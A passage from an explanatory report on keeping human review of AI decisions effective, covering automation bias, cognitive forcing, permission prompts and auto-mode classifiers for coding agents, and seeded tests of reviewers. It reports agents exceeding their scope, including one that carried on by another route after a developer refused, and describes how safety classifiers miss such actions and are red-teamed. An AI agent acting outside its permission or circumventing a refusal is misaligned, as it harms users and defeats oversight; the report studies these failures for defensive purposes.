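The simplest procedure is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants enter a conclusion, their main evidence and a confidence level before they see the AI's output. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or make people stick to a wrong first answer.

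In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's reading from the start, and eight recorded their own first. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. After seeing the AI's reading, the second group changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI.

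On findings that experts seldom dispute, judging first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, they mean that judging first reduces total mistakes only if the AI is wrong in more than a third of cases. In the running example, the AI is wrong in 38% of cases in the stricter queue, so judging first would reduce mistakes there. In the looser queue it is wrong in only 14%, so judging first would be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least three times as much harm as a needless reversal.

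Doctors who answer before seeing the AI's opinion may also benefit less from good advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 physicians written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82% after seeing it, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the AI-first group scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points. The AI was usually right in this trial, so the results are little evidence of whether answering first protects doctors from wrong advice.

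Answering before seeing the AI's output seems to add only a modest amount of time. Fogliato's two groups took about the same time. Everett's physicians averaged 57 seconds more per case when they answered first, or 92 seconds more when the researchers excluded six people who hadn't followed the procedure. According to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a European guide, several studies of chest scans found that reading was faster, and performance only minimally poorer, when the software's results were visible throughout than when they were held back.

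The procedure fails if reviewers see the AI's opinion before forming their own. In a nationwide breast-screening project, the list of waiting scans showed which ones the AI had classified as normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that some radiologists read all the "normal" scans in one program and then switched to another for the rest. An escalation queue always reveals a little of the AI's opinion, because reviewers know that the system had some reason to send them the case.

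### Make agreement take a moment

Judging first is one kind of *cognitive forcing*, a step at the moment of decision that interrupts quick, habitual thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared three kinds with ordinary AI advice. In the first, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third, they had to click to see it. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

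| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong advice, but they still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, which implies that forcing made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right. The three designs did not differ significantly, so a 30-second wait may work about as well as asking people to give a full answer first.

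People who answered before seeing the AI's answer started in the same position as people without AI, about half of whom got these questions right. So many of them must have dropped a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. Fogliato's radiologists, by contrast, kept nearly all of their first answers. Expertise probably explains much of this difference, which suggests that recording a first answer protects novices less than experts.

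Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person study in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The steps failed especially among people with a low *need for cognition*, who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had found a similar pattern on the full task of choosing both ingredients. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right answers from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition, but only from 3% to 6% among the rest.

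### Ask for a reason

A system can also make reviewers write down why they agree or disagree. Mitchell and colleagues suggest prompts at high-stakes moments, such as "what evidence would change your mind?", but this proposal has not been tested in a trial. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research as showing that people rely less on an AI when they have to consider why it might be wrong. That research appears to be the meal experiment, but none of its three designs asked people to do this.

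Many systems ask for a reason only when the reviewer overrides the AI. That saves time, but it makes approval the easier choice. In the looser queue, a perfect reviewer overrides 160 answers and approves 980 a day. If giving a reason takes one minute, explaining only the overrides takes 2.7 hours a day, and explaining every decision takes 19. A quicker way to treat both choices equally is to ask every time for one short fact that the reviewer can get only from the original file, such as the date on the invoice. A free-text box makes it easy to paste in the AI's own explanation.

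The fact reviewers use to check an answer should come from outside the AI, because people defer more when an answer is hard to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Showing the relevant page of a contract next to the AI's summary may therefore help more than adding more explanation.

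A second opinion from an AI isn't necessarily independent evidence either. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but gave it that answer in the same message. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases. The figure was only 3% when the AI hadn't been given an answer and its list was compared with that of a physician who had worked alone. A reviewer who wants an independent check should give the AI the case without the draft decision.

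### When the extra time pays

The main objection to these steps is that they tire reviewers. A reviewer who has to wait, type and click on every case may come to treat the extra step as one more alert to dismiss. The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average, so it can't show whether the forcing steps still work after a month. The designs that participants liked and trusted less also tended to be the ones they did better with when the AI was wrong.

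Adding two minutes to each review takes 10.5 reviewer-hours a day for the 316 cases in the stricter queue and 38 for the 1,140 in the looser queue. Two minutes cost about $1.67 at the earlier rate of $5 for six minutes, and an uncorrected error costs $500. If we ignore needless reversals, the extra step pays for itself when it raises the share of errors that reviewers catch by at least the following amounts.

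| Cases that get the extra step | Share with an error | Extra reviewer-hours a day | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter queue (316) | 38% | 10.5 | 0.9 percentage points |
| Looser queue (1,140) | 14% | 38 | 2.4 percentage points |
| Only the cases the looser policy adds (824) | 5% | 27.5 | 6.9 percentage points |

Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points in the meal experiment when the advice was wrong, so even a small fraction of that gain would justify the step in the stricter queue. The step is much harder to justify for the 824 extra cases.

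The calculation assumes that the organisation pays for the extra hours. Six reviewers working six hours each have almost seven minutes for each of the 316 cases. If a compulsory step takes two of those minutes and nobody hires a seventh reviewer, less than five remain for the case itself. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, the AI's suggestions seemed to influence estimates more strongly under time pressure. Adding the step without adding hours could therefore increase the bias it is meant to reduce. A team that can't add hours should shorten the queue first, then use the step only on cases where an error is most likely or would do the most harm.

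### Add a reader who hasn't seen the first opinion

Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of the errors in the looser queue, or 32 of the 160. If two reviewers read every case and their mistakes are independent, both miss 4% of the errors (20% of 20%), or about six. If they always miss the same ones, the second reviewer catches nothing new and 32 remain. Real pairs fall in between, because some cases are hard for everyone.

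Seeing the same AI advice pushes a pair of reviewers towards the bad end of that range. Sánchez reports that in the mammography experiment described earlier, readers with moderate experience chose the correct category 81.3% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong. Even if neither knew what the other had decided, two such readers would both be wrong on about 57% of the images the AI had labelled wrongly (0.752²), compared with about 3% of those it had labelled correctly. Fogliato's radiologists also agreed with each other more when they saw the AI's reading from the start (Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, compared with 0.49), which a manager could easily mistake for greater reliability.

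Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. In simulations using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten existing datasets, including ones on skin cancer, colonoscopy and fake videos, the procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received the AI's advice.

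If the person is right with probability *h*, the AI with probability *a*, and all errors are independent, the procedure's accuracy is

h × a + h² × (1 − a) + (1 − h) × a × h

With *h* = 80% and *a* = 86%, this comes to about 92%, which is better than either alone. The weakness is in the middle term, because when the AI is wrong, both people have to be right to correct it, and the chance of that is only 64%. Real errors also overlap. When the first person had correctly disagreed with the AI, the tie-breaker rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* makes the same point about eye photographs, where a further reader can correct the AI's errors only if the human readers don't share them.

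The procedure was 10.4 points more accurate than giving people AI advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. In the looser queue, this would mean about 102 fewer needless reversals a day but 19 more uncorrected errors. That is a good exchange unless an uncorrected error does more than about five times as much harm as a needless reversal.

For those more serious errors, a better rule is to stop the case if either reader objects. Two independent readers who each catch 80% of errors would then catch 96% together, though they would also overturn more correct answers. Every case would need a second reading, which takes about 32 hours a day for the stricter queue. Tie-breakers would take about ten hours a day if people and the AI disagreed on a third of cases, as they did on average in Berger's data.

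### Breaks and rotation

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shared shifts for long tasks, and rotation between AI-assisted and unassisted work. These are proposals, so the support for them comes from evidence that people get worse over a session. Suppose each of the six reviewers handles 190 cases a day from the looser queue, and their catch rate falls by 0.12 percentage points per case, as in the 1997 mammography study. Without a break, their catch rate averages about 11 points below its starting level. With three evenly spaced breaks that each restore them fully, it averages about 3 points below that level, and they catch roughly 14 more errors.

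Three 15-minute breaks for six people take 4.5 hours and cost $225, while 14 errors cost $7,000. Even if real breaks prevented only a tenth of those errors, they would save more than they cost. As with friction, the organisation has to add staff hours to cover the breaks. If reviewers must finish the same 190 cases in less time, they will rush the rest of the day.

Unlike breaks, rotation to unassisted work is meant to preserve the skill reviewers need to disagree with the AI. Its benefits take longer to appear, and it costs more because reviewers spend part of the week doing work the AI could have done.

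### Which training helps

The results from the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan fit the 2010 review's conclusion that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Buçinca and colleagues also cite clinical research in which steps taken at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases. But *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) notes that many studies of such teaching have methodological problems, so they may not test it fairly.

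Letting people experience the system's failures has better support than warning them about failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who experienced some of the aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, but not thoroughly enough to remove the risk, so the result doesn't contradict the review. The experiment was small and short.

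Training should include the AI's real mistakes on the organisation's own cases, mixed with correct answers, and tell people afterwards which were which. Product demonstrations often show only successes. In the mammography experiment, the researchers deliberately made the first ten suggestions correct so that readers would trust the system. A new reviewer who sees only successes in the first week is prepared in much the same way. Training that shows only mistakes, however, may teach people to distrust everything.

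Expertise in the underlying work also protects people against automation bias. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which the AI had sometimes marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as normal without the AI, but only 23% when they saw its false marks. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times. The mammography experiment showed that this protection isn't complete, but the aneurysm results suggest that a month of supervised casework may be more useful than another course on how language models work.

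### Blame and rewards

Reviewers also consider what will happen to them if they are wrong. Suppose a reviewer thinks the AI has a probability *q* of being wrong. Approving risks blame for a wrong approval (*A*), and overriding risks blame for a wrong override (*O*). Someone who wants to minimise blame overrides only when

q > O / (O + A)

If both mistakes bring equal blame, the reviewer overrides when the AI is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If a wrong override means a meeting with the manager, while people excuse a wrong approval as the AI's mistake, the blame for a wrong override (*O*) might be three times the blame for a wrong approval (*A*). The reviewer then overrides only when the AI is more than 75% likely to be wrong. But if an uncorrected error costs the organisation $5,000 and a needless reversal costs $500, the reviewer should override whenever the AI is more than 9% likely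 to be wrong.

Holding reviewers accountable and paying them for accuracy can both improve reviewing. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice asked for it less often and gave more correct answers when they were paid for accuracy.

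Reviewers' decisions depend partly on what they expect to answer for. In an experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers accepted about 14% fewer AI recommendations when a human-resources evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI. That helps only if the rejected recommendations were wrong. A manager who monitors the override rate may get more overrides without better decisions, and one who rewards cases closed per hour will probably get quick approvals.

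A fairer policy is to judge wrong approvals and wrong overrides by the same standard, based on what the reviewer could have known at the time, and to weight them by the harm they do. Nobody who gains from an approval should give it, as Mitchell and colleagues also recommend. Besides approving or overriding, reviewers need the option to say they can't tell and pass the case to a specialist without losing credit. People are less willing to admit they can't tell once an AI has offered them an answer, even a wrong one.

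## Decide which actions of an AI agent need approval

An AI agent's actions often take effect at once, so someone has to decide beforehand which ones need a person's approval. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from software development, where agents are already widely used.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* defines an agent as a language model inside software that lets it work in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result and plans the next step. The software can pause the loop to ask for approval.

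In a coding tool, this pause is called a *permission prompt*. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in an online shop. The agent reads some files, edits one and proposes a command that runs the shop's tests. The developer can typically allow the command once, allow all such commands from then on, or refuse it.

Agents differ in when they require approval. Claude Code's manual mode requires it for edits and commands but not for reading files in the project, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026). OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off area with limited access to files and the internet, and requires approval only for actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. Other agents, such as Devin, have the user approve a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found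 that most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little to judge by.

### One dangerous command

The permission-prompt test mentioned earlier compares people directly with software. Anthropic published the results in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

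Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if approved. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's *classifier*, the AI model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic reported the totals and the two disagreements, and the other cells follow by subtraction.

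| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline fits the earlier evidence on alert fatigue. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures compare different people, and session length was not randomized. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start. Fatigue within the session also can't explain most of the misses, because even testers who had seen few prompts let about 83% of the dangerous commands through.

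The testers had less to lose than a developer whose own work is at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Each tester got only one planted command, so we can't tell whether a few testers were very careful or all of them were occasionally careful. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and obviously dangerous commands may be the kind its classifier handles best. The 13.6% may not hold for developers at work, but these problems would have to be very large to account for a gap of 75 percentage points.

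### Harmless actions that the classifier blocks

Comparing the testers with the classifier also requires knowing how many harmless commands each blocked, because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones. Anthropic did not report those numbers for this study. The closest figure comes from its earlier article on how it built auto mode. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions.

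The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower stage then reasons about the flagged ones and releases most of them, but it also releases some dangerous ones. On 52 real actions in which the agent exceeded what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% after the filter to 17% after both stages. Because the sample is so small, the true share missed after both stages could plausibly be 9% to 30%.

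In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had approved. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code.

Vague requests cause much higher error rates. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested the automatic checkers in three products on 128 tasks that deliberately left unclear what the agent was allowed to touch. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files, and the checker approves. The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits, such as "only files owned by Alex", and resubmitted the same actions.

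| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked | Out-of-scope approved, limits stated | Permitted blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% | 20% | 2% |

In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything it had read, so even a perfect checker could only have guessed the rule. A stronger model missed at least as many out-of-scope actions with Codex and Qwen Code. It missed fewer with Claude Code, but only because it refused to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block.

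Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When the agents repeated the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. But the researchers wrote those sentences from the answer key, and a busy developer's version would have gaps. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) similarly found that rules written with examples and counterexamples improved detection in all 23 models tested and reduced false alarms in 21. Beno works for a company that sells approval tools.

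### Prompts and plans in real use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic's August announcement. The 97% covers only the prompts that users saw, and many users had turned some or all prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands skip approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

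The difference between prompts and plans suggests that people push back when they get something worth judging. A plan arrives once, before the work starts, and describes in plain language what the agent intends to do, whereas a prompt interrupts the work with one technical step whose purpose may be unclear.

But there are other explanations. Plans may deserve rejection more often than single commands, most of which are harmless. Developers often reject a plan to get a better draft, perhaps because the design is clumsy rather than dangerous. People who ask for plans may also be more careful, or have harder tasks. The data don't show whether users would notice a dangerous step in the middle of a sensible plan. Researchers could test this by planting the same dangerous step in plans for some testers and in single prompts for others.

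An approved plan doesn't control which commands the agent later runs. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as an accurate guide to what the agent would do. Approving plans is safer if software compares each later action with the plan and pauses the agent when they differ.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. "Serious" meant at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

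These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose the system flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode lets agents work for longer. About six of the flagged manual sessions and seven of the flagged auto-mode sessions would be harmful, so auto mode would look safer while causing slightly more harm. Users also chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The comparison is mildly encouraging about auto mode, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiment.

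### How experienced users supervise agents

People who use agents a lot approve fewer individual steps. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, in about 9% of turns, up from about 5%. Experienced users seem to let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

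That may be a sensible way to work, but the figures don't show that it is safer. Users who no longer get approval prompts can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so some of the extra interruptions may replace refusals. Anthropic notes, in the text The Greek Courier reposted, that manual approval was the default at the time, so part of the change may be users adjusting the settings to their preference. An interruption can also come too late to stop an action that takes a second and can't be reversed.

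Developers who carefully check an agent's code don't necessarily do the same for its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to look less closely at the actions they were asked to approve.

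About 65% of the same developers wanted an agent to stop and ask before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to do so when instructions were ambiguous. In practice, they stepped in more often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%).

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Nearly all were more willing to let an agent read than write, and 62% said they would never give it sensitive data. But 21% of the developers in the other survey often approved access to passwords and other sensitive files without close review. The samples differ, but people may well approve more in practice than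 they say they would.

### Replace most prompts with automatic checks

Anthropic and OpenAI have moved towards automatic checks backed by fixed limits. By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). OpenAI reports that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with its automatic reviewer, which approves around 99% of the actions it reviews.

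The planted-command experiment is good evidence for this approach when a command is plainly dangerous, but the results on vague requests show where it fails. A checker can also fail because the command's text doesn't reveal its effects. *"Shall We Approve?"* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because each project has its own file that defines what "clean" means.

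The Caper system runs an agent's command in an isolated environment, lists what changed and has an AI model compare the changes with the user's request. It then keeps the changes or restores the earlier state. On 102 tasks with harmful code hidden inside an ordinary-looking tool, harm occurred in 7.8% with Caper and in at least 35% with six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. It can't undo a sent email or a payment, so it cuts off internet access during the trial run.

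A person at the same screen is a poor check on the classifier. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. If they had reviewed everything it allowed, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% for the classifier alone to 89.6% for both together.

Outside testing works better. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic then strengthened it. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across those attacks and a set that Anthropic never saw. An organisation can do something similar by replaying its own past incidents after every update and having a specialist read a sample of the actions the classifier allowed. Fixed limits make an organisation less dependent on the classifier. For example, if the sandbox has no internet connection, the agent can't send customer records to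 a stranger, even after a wrong approval.

### Keep people and change what they review

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an agent wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. They propose redesigning the task so that the agent finishes a meaningful unit of work before showing all its changes together, software checks whatever needs no judgement, and people decide the consequential steps. They also warn of a feedback loop if developers train agents on users' approvals, because tired users may teach agents to produce plans that are easy to skim and accept.

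Their position paper reports no trial, and the data only partly support it. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with larger units of work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people outside the software industry supervised 18 simulated actions described in plain language, such as buying travel insurance nobody had requested. Those who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven that went beyond the task. That is far better than the testers did with dangerous commands, but the session was short and overreach was much more common, at more than a third of the actions.

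Yan's study also shows that more control doesn't always give more protection. Another group, who wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, blocked only about 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and, when asked, approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. Some participants joined this group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

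The two sides differ less in practice than in their arguments. Mitchell and colleagues want automatic checks to support people, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Ask only about actions that can't be reversed

Requiring approval only for a short list of irreversible actions would take little time and would match what developers say they want. None of these studies tested such a list directly. The planted-command results suggest that cutting the number of prompts won't be enough, because testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

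Approval prompts for the actions on a short list therefore need to describe each action's effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. A developer can check a prompt that says "Delete 14 shared branches, five of which hold a colleague's unfinished work", but the command itself may show only a pattern that matches the branches' names.

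A refusal also has to cover both the command and its aim. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests, then found that the agent had carried on by another route. Finding a safer route is useful, but few approval prompts let the user choose between "don't read my password file" and "don't do anything that needs my password".

The evidence best supports using fixed limits and automatic checks for most actions and human approval for the few that could do lasting harm.

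### Sort ten actions

For each action that the agent fixing the online shop might take, the team can ask whether they would ever want the agent to do it, whether anyone could reverse it, whom it would affect, and whether the command could do more than its text shows.

| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shop's source code | Allow | Changes nothing, and these files hold no secrets |
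| Edit a source file in the project | Allow | Version control keeps the old copy |
| Run the project's tests | Check automatically | A test script can run any code |
| Delete downloaded libraries | Check automatically | The agent can download them again, if the folder is the right one |
| Install a new library | Check automatically | Software can compare it with an approved list |
| Delete old branches from the shared server | Ask a person | They may hold colleagues' work |
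| Change the live customer database | Ask a person | A mistake affects real orders |
| Email all customers | Ask a person | Nobody can unsend it |
| Post access keys on a public site | Forbid | The task never requires it |
| Loosen its own permission settings | Forbid | It would remove the other limits |

Some commands look dangerous but are harmless. Turan's test set includes deleting downloaded libraries to catch overcautious guards. Context can also move an action to another row. Running the tests needs a person's approval if they connect to the live database, and changing a database may need only an automatic check if it is a disposable copy.

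Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, of which 130 are allowed without a check, 67 go to the automatic check and three go to the developer. If the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, the developer will see a wrong block about once every four days. At the 10% to 37% that Yang and colleagues measured on vague requests, there would be 7 to 25 a day, and the developer would soon be tempted to switch the check off. When the requests stated what the agent may touch, the rate was 2% to 3%, or one or two wrong blocks a day, so writing down these limits is probably the easiest improvement available.

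A team that has approved fifty database changes in a row may want to move such changes to the automatic check. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approval can reflect fatigue or time pressure instead of a considered preference. First, the team should have someone reread those fifty changes and confirm that each one should have been approved.

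## Test whether reviewers still catch errors

An approval rate depends on how often the AI is right as well as on how well its reviewers judge. Suppose a share *b* of cases are bad, and reviewers stop a share *d* of the bad cases and, wrongly, a share *f* of the good ones. The approval rate is then

b × (1 − d) + (1 − b) × (1 − f)

An approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers catch errors. If 3% of cases are bad, a 97% approval rate could come from reviewers who stop every bad case and no good ones, or from reviewers who miss every bad case and stop about 3% of the good ones. The override rate is 100% minus the approval rate, so it has the same weakness. Short review times are ambiguous too.

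An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. That figure can't show whether the officers were judging for themselves, because it combines cases where the recommendation was right with cases where it was wrong.

An organisation therefore needs both *d*, the share of bad cases its reviewers catch, and *f*, the share of good cases they wrongly stop. The cost rule for the threshold also uses *d* and *f*, but the 90% catch rate there was only an assumption.

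Tests should measure what reviewers do, not just ask how much they trust the AI. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour, such as accepting a wrong answer, and distinguishes it from trust. People may also rely on an AI to save time or reduce their workload, so a reviewer who distrusts it may still approve its mistakes.

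### Plant known errors

Some real errors never come to light, and others take months to surface. A *seeded test* gives a quicker result by placing a known error among real cases and recording whether the reviewer catches it. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for AI advice and compares it with the fake scam emails companies send to their own staff. An insurer could run such a test as follows.

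1. Choose a mistake the AI could plausibly make. Its own past mistakes are the best source. Another is to have a language model write the error. Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to mislead the user, and it gave a wrong answer to a heart question with a convincing explanation. Without that instruction, it usually answered correctly.
2. Check that a few experienced reviewers can solve the case without the AI's answer. Otherwise, a miss reveals little about trust in the AI.
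3. Put the case in the ordinary queue, with the confidence score and wording the AI would normally give. Tell staff in advance that tests happen, but not when.
4. Make sure the decision can't take effect. The software should intercept whatever the reviewer decides and, if the test used a live claim, return that claim to the queue with the AI's original answer.
5. Score what the reviewer does. Correcting the error or sending it to a specialist counts as a catch. Rejecting the claim for an unrelated reason doesn't.
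6. Show the reviewer the result soon afterwards, along with the evidence that revealed the error. Then remove the test from any records used to train the AI or to calculate its error rate.

The fourth step is hardest when decisions are urgent. In one example from Hunter and colleagues, an AI drafts doctors' emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a planted medical mistake. The email system blocks sending during the test, and doctors can suspend the tests when a patient needs an immediate reply. For nuclear command and control, Hunter and colleagues would allow such tests only in a dedicated training environment.

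They report no results, but they suggest a trial with at least 150 medical students. Some would work alone, some with AI advice, and some with AI advice plus one or two planted errors and feedback. The trial would show whether the tests reduce over-reliance and whether students then start rejecting good advice. Researchers have already used planted errors to measure performance, such as the cancers added to a breast-screening clinic's work and the dangerous commands shown to Claude Code testers. People missed many of these errors, but the studies didn't examine whether regular testing helps people catch more.

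### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports have the most experience with seeded tests. In *threat image projection*, software adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the security screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately reveals whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener has to check the bag again without the added image. The system also displays a message when the screener misses a fake item, as *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes.

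Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. To find out how many tests it takes to tell a good screener from a poor one, they measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck.

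| Reliability wanted | Tests needed per screener, first six months | Tests needed per screener, last six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 |

A reliability of 0.7 is enough to compare groups, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. The number of tests needed rose because the average score rose and screeners' scores differed less. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the easy images as the average catch rate approaches 90%.

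They also checked the scores against 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught a smaller share of these (79%) than of the projected images, but those who did well on one kind of test tended to do well on the other. For a screener with an average chance of passing a covert test, a projected-image score one standard deviation higher would correspond to a chance of about 85% instead of 79%.

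The scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overstate how many real threats those screeners would catch. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a moderate correlation between the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another, so the scores may not be useful for comparing screeners in every setting.

In the running example, each of the six reviewers sees 190 cases a day from the looser queue. If 1% of those cases are tests, it takes about ten weeks to collect a hundred tests per person. If 0.1% are tests, it takes about two years. At the airport, 2.9% of images contained a fake threat.

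### Thirty tests are too few

Suppose the six reviewers take five tests each and catch 27 of the 30 planted errors, or 90%. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true catch rates compatible with that result, runs from about 74% to 97%. If they catch 270 of 300, it narrows to between 86% and 93%. Both intervals are slightly too narrow if the tests include several attempts by the same person or copies of the same error, because those results tend to be correlated.

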